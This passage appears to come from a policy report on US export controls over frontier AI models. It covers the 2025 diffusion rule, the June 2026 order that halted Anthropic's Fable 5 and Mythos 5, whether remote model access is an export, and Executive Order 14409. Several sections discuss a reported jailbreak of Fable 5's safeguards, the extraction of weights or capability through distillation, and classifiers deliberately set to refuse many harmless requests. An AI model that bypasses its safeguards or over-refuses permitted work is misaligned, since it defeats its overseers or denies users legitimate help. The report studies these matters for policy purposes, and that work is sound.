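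The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. BIS wanted people worldwide to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. Because BIS worried that someone might copy the weights out through a connection a little at a time, data centres had to limit how fast each connection could send out data. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the permitted speed, the data centre could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

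For a 2-terabyte file of weights, the six-month test sets a limit of about 127 kilobytes per second, far more than a chatbot needs to send text to one user. Distillation needs only the model's answers, so it could continue under that limit.

### Objections and replies

Most of the opposition concerned chips. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the government had drafted more than 200 pages of rules in secret, and said they would weaken American companies without improving security. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that the rule would give Chinese competitors most of the world's chip market. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the limits on how many chips middle-tier countries could buy. He argued that customers there would turn to China if they could not count on getting American chips.

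The European Commission objected that the rule divided the European Union, whose members share a single market. Only 10 of the 27 member states were in the top tier. Two senior commissioners said selling the EU advanced chips without limits was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Close US partners such as Poland, Israel and Singapore were in the middle tier.

BIS had answered some of this in the rule itself, arguing that a worldwide licence requirement was the most effective way to keep chips from reaching China through foreign subsidiaries. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that Chinese manufacturers could not yet make enough advanced chips to replace American ones abroad. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted it to let middle-tier countries get more chips through agreements between governments, and to lower the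 limit on what buyers could import without a licence.

Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia would have lost sales, while Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models, and the rule did not restrict that access. The prediction that customers would switch to Chinese suppliers was uncertain for chips, given China's limited production, but more plausible for weights. A middle-tier company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could not easily get one covered by 4E091, but it could download an open model, and by early 2025 several of the best were Chinese. The rule changed little for companies content to use a model over the internet.

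### The rule that BIS never enforced

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the agency would withdraw the rule and replace it. Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the 2025 rule. As grounds for withdrawal, the announcement cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to "second-tier status". It did not discuss whether 10^26 was the right limit or whether compute was the right measure.

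The withdrawal then stalled. The department wrote on its webpage that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF of the same announcement it wrote that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, to examine what the announcement had done. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that, a year after the announcement, the department had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the rule. The rule and 4E091 were still legally in effect.

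The department argued that its announcement only began a longer process. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal but not for the decision to stop enforcement, which was final and applied to every company at once. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress for review. This conclusion did not make BIS start enforcing the diffusion rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule as still in the regulations and still not enforced some weeks or months later. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November 2026.

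When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for advanced model weights, but the department sent Anthropic a letter instead of relying on that entry.

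## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by name in a letter to Anthropic. The letter contained no compute figure, test score or description of a forbidden ability. The restriction also applied to people who used the models over the internet, whereas 4E091 covered only weights. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Lawyers soon disputed whether such access is an export.

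### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, including many about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

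Commerce Secretary Lutnick's is-informed letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide". Anthropic also needed a licence to give them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

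Besides the interim-control power in section 1758, Lutnick cited a part of the EAR on foreign military intelligence. That part covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to customers in Canada and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain what a military intelligence service would do with the models.

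US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and kept its other models running. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials expected the shutdown and used export law to take Fable away from Americans too.

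After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 US institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

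The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was now relying on control over customers. Officials could vet a hundred or so institutions, but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable to. The annex worked like the Entity List in reverse, since it named the organisations that could receive the model and left everyone else restricted.

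Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter says Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He said in a public post that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

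Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's promises in more detail. Anthropic would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would tell officials about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Although it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners, at home and abroad, should receive Mythos 5.

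### What the bypass exposed

The order came after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to The Wall Street Journal.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the government's side the day after the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also said the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that the government had acted reluctantly. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who described export controls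 to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

This account depends on the connection between the two models. If Fable's safeguards fail completely, a member of the public can use Mythos's abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown concluded from the reported abilities that the risk of use by foreign military intelligence had some factual basis.

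Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. On 12 June, it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

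The company attributed the result to how it had set Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. It had deliberately made them block many harmless requests, so that a dangerous one would have to look very safe to get through. A minor bypass can unlock some of these harmless requests without exposing anything dangerous. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

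Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. The company said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, had examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent his letter, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

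Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this argument, since it had filed confidentially to go public and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. But its comparison named particular models and tasks, which the government could check, while Sacks and the other officials described the danger in general terms. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They wrote that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

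The public evidence supports Anthropic's position that Amazon's researchers had not exposed an unusual ability. It is less informative about what a more determined attacker could have obtained from Fable, and it does not settle what happened in the hours before the letter. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had moved quickly to address the bypass, but it did not describe the calls in which, by Sacks's account, Amodei refused.

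### Suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was fighting in court. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

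CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) reports that Senator Angus King, an independent, said the administration's known hostility to Anthropic made him sceptical of the order. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that political appointees were making decisions that belonged to experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, thought the administration was right to treat the models' abilities as a security matter but didn't want the response to hurt American companies or defenders.

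Critics also thought the order was inconsistent with chip policy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government was letting Nvidia sell stronger chips to China while cutting close allies off from models they were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

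Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. The treatment of OpenAI gives his denial some support. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, yet on 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. But the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution three days after Anthropic's. The difference could be due to hostility to Anthropic, to officials being in a hurry with Fable already on sale, or to both.

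### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks what technical evaluations the decision was based on and who carried them out. The members wanted to know whether the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked what criteria it would use to lift the restriction, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. They requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick's second letter was dated the same day.

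Kessler, the head of BIS, faced some of the same questions on 14 July at a House hearing on his agency's budget. In his prepared statement, he asked for more enforcement staff and did not mention Anthropic (Kessler, 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). When members raised the subject, he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

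Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had made that evaluation itself, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. He did not say what CAISI had found, so members still could not compare the government's evidence with Anthropic's.

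Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models and presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. But he told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

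Five Democratic senators were still asking for the standards in August. In a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass, a flaw that the developer can fix, and an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List whose share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, but customers may have acted differently.

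### What another developer could learn

Suppose a rival company sold worldwide access to a model about as good as Fable 5 at finding software flaws. For the first few days, the company could not read the letter, which was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It could then see that its model was not on the list and needed no new licence at that point, but it could not work out what would put the model on the list later.

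The letters to Nvidia in 2022 and 2025 were more informative, because they also covered any of its other chips that matched the named ones on stated measures. Engineers could check a new chip against those. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no such clause, and a developer could look for the underlying standard only in the reasons officials gave. These reasons differed. The official line was the risk from foreign military intelligence, and Sacks emphasised the bypass. Transformer cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Semafor reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. (Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass.)

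If officials applied each reason consistently, it would lead to a different control:

| Reason for the order | Other models it would cover | When the control would end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Any model useful for that work | No stated condition |
| A bypass exposed a serious cyber ability | Any model with that ability and a known bypass | When the developer fixes the bypass |
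| The government needed time to strengthen its defences | Any model equally good at attacking them | Probably within weeks |
| A partner had close links to China | Any sensitive model with such a customer | No stated condition |

The second reason would cover the most models if officials counted every narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that this standard would stop nearly all new releases, because testers can find some way around any current model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) agrees that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. Officials would therefore need to specify how serious a bypass must be to count, and the letter included no guidance on this.

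Naming a model has advantages. Anthropic knew at once which products to withdraw, without estimating training compute or waiting for a laboratory to run tests. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to fit just under the limits in 3A090, which a company cannot do when a rule names a model. The government could also impose the restriction within days of a release and lift it as quickly.

But a name is a poor way to define software that its developer keeps changing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names mainly because they have different safeguards. Yet Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic added a new classifier, even though the government then considered it safe enough to release. If Anthropic had sold the same underlying model under a third name, the list, read literally, would not have covered it. Lutnick's central sentence referred more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", which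 might have covered a later version of either but not a rival's equivalent.

Other developers did learn from the June letters that they could lower their risk by showing a model to officials early and delaying the release if asked. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they stayed out of the voluntary review process, which President Trump had created ten days before the order. But cooperating did not guarantee that a developer would avoid an order, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch.

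On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a more measurable standard, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attack still takes, and how easily someone else could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in the Amazon report would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. The proposal did not set a score at which a government should restrict a model.

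## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to keep foreigners from using two AI models that never left Anthropic's servers. The 2018 act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, reexports and transfers, so the order depended on whether using a model counts as one of these. Every definition of sensitive AI, whether based on training compute, test results or a model's name, limits who may have the weights, and if use counts too, it also limits who may use the model.

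Lutnick's letter covered the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", as IAPS quotes it, and the release of the model to a foreign person. It did not define "the model". IAPS considers it unclear whether the letter covered remote use, and infers only that Anthropic thought it did. Lutnick's second letter supports Anthropic's reading because it allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions, which presumably wanted to use the model rather than hold its weights.

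Under the EAR, an export includes any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Inside the country, a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS limits "release" to inspection and spoken or written exchange. These definitions apply differently to the weights, access to the running model and the model's individual answers.

### The weights

Model weights fit export rules best because a developer can copy the file and send it abroad. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and BIS treated them as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091.

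However, technology has to be "necessary" for developing, producing or using some item under the 2018 act, or "required" for it under the EAR, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any such item for the models. A lawyer could answer that the item is the model itself, which nobody can use without its weights. But if the weights make up most of the model, this comes close to saying that they are necessary for using themselves.

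The other difficulty is that weights resemble object code, since a computer uses them but a person cannot read the developer's ideas in them. If a court classed weights as object code, sending them abroad would still be an export, but giving them to a foreign engineer in California would not be, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. The classification matters most to the laboratories' own staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worried the government.

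A company can also send weights abroad without the transfer counting as an export. A rule BIS adopted in 2016 excludes transfers of unclassified technology if the company encrypts the technology end to end to a federal standard, does not give a third party the means of decrypting it, and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. A US developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Germany. Running the model there would probably fall outside the exclusion, because the computer has to decrypt the weights first.

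Weights that a developer publishes are not subject to the EAR, but the status of stolen weights is less clear. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) describes a comment that the definition of "published" did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws covered such cases, but it did not say whether the posted information would remain subject to export controls.

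### Access to the running model

A chatbot's user never receives the weights, and BIS considered similar services in three advisory opinions.

In the first, dated 13 January 2009, a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. However, sending them controlled software or unpublished manuals would be an export.

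The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud company whose foreign IT staff could see customers' controlled data. BIS concluded that the company did not need deemed export licences for these staff because it was not the exporter of the data. Nixon Peabody (2011) complained that the opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on users.

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to using a chatbot, in which customers use programs on a server without downloading them. BIS reasoned that a foreign customer sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". This applied even to certain encryption programs that some foreign governments could use on a US server but could not have downloaded without a licence. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export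 Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating each use as a possible export.

The 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained then that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release of the model.

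The government's strongest reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model may eventually use distillation to obtain much of what the weights would provide. The Harvard essay compares this to object code. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access a release.

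The comparison with object code is helpful but not decisive. BIS explicitly excluded object code, whereas no rule mentions access to models, and distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program. But distillation produces a different model and does not reveal the original's weights. It also takes a great many questions, so the risk would justify a limit on bulk use more easily than a ban on asking a single question.

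The government could also rely on a provision about software keys that BIS added in December 2024. A key that lets a customer use a program falls under the same control-list entry as the program, and an API key arguably lets a customer use a model in the same way. However, the provision refers to the "initial export" of the software, which suggests that BIS meant programs already on the customer's own machines.

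If access did count as releasing the model, Anthropic could still have argued that Fable 5 was published software, which the EAR do not apply to. The EAR's examples of publication include subscriptions that anyone can buy, and Fable 5 was on sale to the general public. But people must also be free to pass published software on, and a Fable subscriber has no copy to pass on. The argument would have been weaker still for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

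### Answers as controlled technology

BIS qualified its 2014 opinion by saying that although the customer received no software, "there may be export of technology". The data a server returns can contain controlled information.

Suppose a user in an embargoed country asks an American model to design a controlled radar component, and the model produces a workable design. An American engineer would need a licence to email the user the same design. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the model's answer is controlled too, because the legal definition of technology depends on what the information is for, not who or what produced it.

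The Law Reform Institute tested whether current models can produce such information. It worked with an expert on the State Department's arms export rules to put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how useful they would be to a weapons programme.

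The article concludes that the developer is probably the exporter, since it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Treating the developer as the exporter seems to conflict with the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said that a cloud provider was not the exporter of data its customers produced. But those customers were running programs on data they had supplied, whereas a chatbot can give its user technical knowledge that the user didn't already have.

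Many answers would escape control because they repeat published information. But an answer might be controlled if the model combines scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, since sending a reply to one person does not publish it. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. An answer that a Canadian in Canada can receive freely may need a licence for a South African in the United States. A developer has to make this decision for millions of answers, and users can lie about where they are.

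Laboratories have the same problem internally. An employee from abroad may obtain controlled information from an unreleased model with fewer safeguards, which would be a deemed export. The developer at least knows who the user is. The article recommends the plans that universities and defence companies already use, which include screening staff and logging what they do.

Applied to Fable 5, this theory would cover answers that contain information necessary for making or using controlled cyberattack tools, but not a translated contract or a summary of a novel. Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign use would therefore also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers. This was the factual dispute between Anthropic and the government. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that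 their answers would help to make. Answers that nobody has yet requested are only "potential", and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

### The two powers behind the order

Both of the powers that Lutnick cited apply to exports and transfers, so neither settles whether access is one.

The interim-control power in 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) fits a worldwide ban fairly well, because Congress did not limit it to certain countries. However, section 4817 calls for public comment and for several departments to identify the technology, and the June order had not gone through interagency review. The government could respond that interim controls exist for cases too urgent to wait for those steps.

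The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in one of the listed countries. The best argument for applying this to everyone is that access is very easy to divert. A customer in Canada could share a password with someone in China, or forward the answers, so a ban limited to Chinese customers might achieve little. But an American customer could do the same, and the order did not restrict American customers. The argument also has no obvious limit, since almost any software could pass through a third country. According to another Just Security analysis, BIS has often used is-informed letters against specific foreign customers, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

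Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts certain activities of US persons, including services, whether or not they involve an export. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that a cloud provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. The section now also covers some support for foreign military intelligence. A developer that knew a foreign military intelligence agency was using its model could therefore break the law without exporting anything. This would be a sounder basis for cutting off particular customers, but it could hardly justify cutting off every foreigner.

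The Harvard essay also considers sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers more kinds of dealings than the EAR, and the Treasury Department has used it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. But Congress barred its use against "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

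### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS clear authority over remote use. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill that December, and the House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

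The sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. The two texts differ greatly in what they would mean for AI models:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
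| Type of access | Any network connection, including cloud services | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Use of a chatbot | Apparently covered | Not covered |

Under the House text, the commerce secretary would have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to write rules on which remote uses need a licence. A Canadian who uses an American chatbot could fall under such rules. The Senate text would not affect that person, but it would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train its own model.

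IAPS finds the Senate text too narrow even for its main purpose, because a company could train a model on a managed platform instead of renting machines directly. It recommends covering such platforms. It also suggests that Congress could use the bill to state what BIS may and may not control in ordinary online software, which includes access to models.

The bill is also relevant to the June order. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked authority over remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor, has said that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. This is evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in 2026, but weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

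In late June 2026 the bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee, and supporters were campaigning for it with endorsements such as FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). After the June order, IAPS wrote a brief recommending that the committee change the bill.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

A court might have decided the question in the summer of 2026. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement.

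Legion's main argument was that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint invoked both the 2018 act and the emergency-powers act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were exempt as informational materials. But that exemption is in the emergency-powers act, and Lutnick had relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exemption. The argument that access is not a release was therefore more relevant to the order.

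The case ended before a judge could rule on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion dropped its suit after it regained access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the company's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so another customer could raise the question again, but only if a future order lasts long enough for a court to hear the case.

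### Free speech

Even if Congress gave BIS clear authority, the First Amendment might limit how the bureau could use it. The judges in the *Bernstein* case treated encryption source code as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas. Their decision was later withdrawn, so it does not bind other courts.

This reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A developer might answer that publishing weights, like publishing source code, lets other researchers examine and build on its work. That argument is stronger for an open-weight model than for one whose weights a company keeps secret while selling access.

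A control on a model's answers would fit the EAR's definition of technology better than a control on access, but it would be more open to a free-speech challenge because answers are closer to ordinary speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a language model to create, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

A licensing system raises a separate objection because it can stop people from speaking until an official gives permission, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licences for releasing a model or offering it through an API, even if the First Amendment applies, because a formal licensing process can include safeguards for developers. They also believe Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise such a system.

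The June order had few safeguards of that kind. Lutnick's first letter gave no criteria for granting a licence, which left officials with the kind of open-ended discretion that the *Bernstein* majority had objected to. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections from the start, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. If Congress followed this advice and wrote criteria, deadlines and court review into the law, developers would have those protections regardless of how the courts classified weights.

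## Executive Order 14409 and its classified capability threshold

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which defines a sensitive model by its abilities. A "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber abilities reach a threshold on a classified test. Most developers cannot see the test or the threshold, so they cannot work out for themselves whether the order covers a model. The order sets up a voluntary review before release rather than an export control, and critics doubt that the leading developers are free to refuse the review.

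### The text of the order

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments 60 days to build the test and set the threshold. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

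The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult CISA and White House officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, designating individual models, or both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to mean designating models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. On either reading, an intelligence agency makes the final decision, and the Commerce Department only advises.

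The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer can also help choose the partners. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

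Trusted partners are meant to use the models to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A designation can therefore speed up a model's delivery to some users while delaying it for others, whereas an entry on the export control list only restricts access.

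The definition covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good enough at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, such as a major developer declining to take part, officials drawing the criteria too narrowly, or the review being too short to find the risks. The report also warns that gathering details of many advanced models in federal computer systems would attract attackers.

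Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 leaves the existing legal powers of every agency intact, including the Commerce Department's power to send is-informed letters. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

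### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials began to influence releases before the test was due. OpenAI had planned to offer its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could.

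The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It also cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the models publicly the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

The models were released first to partners and then to the public, a sequence similar to the one in the order, but officials had no finished framework to apply. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that the episode left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have approved access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

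Google took a similar approach with less friction, and said on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before releasing it. Anthropic had also let officials test Fable 5 before its launch, so by late July all three leading US developers of closed models had involved the government before a release.

### The framework of August 2026

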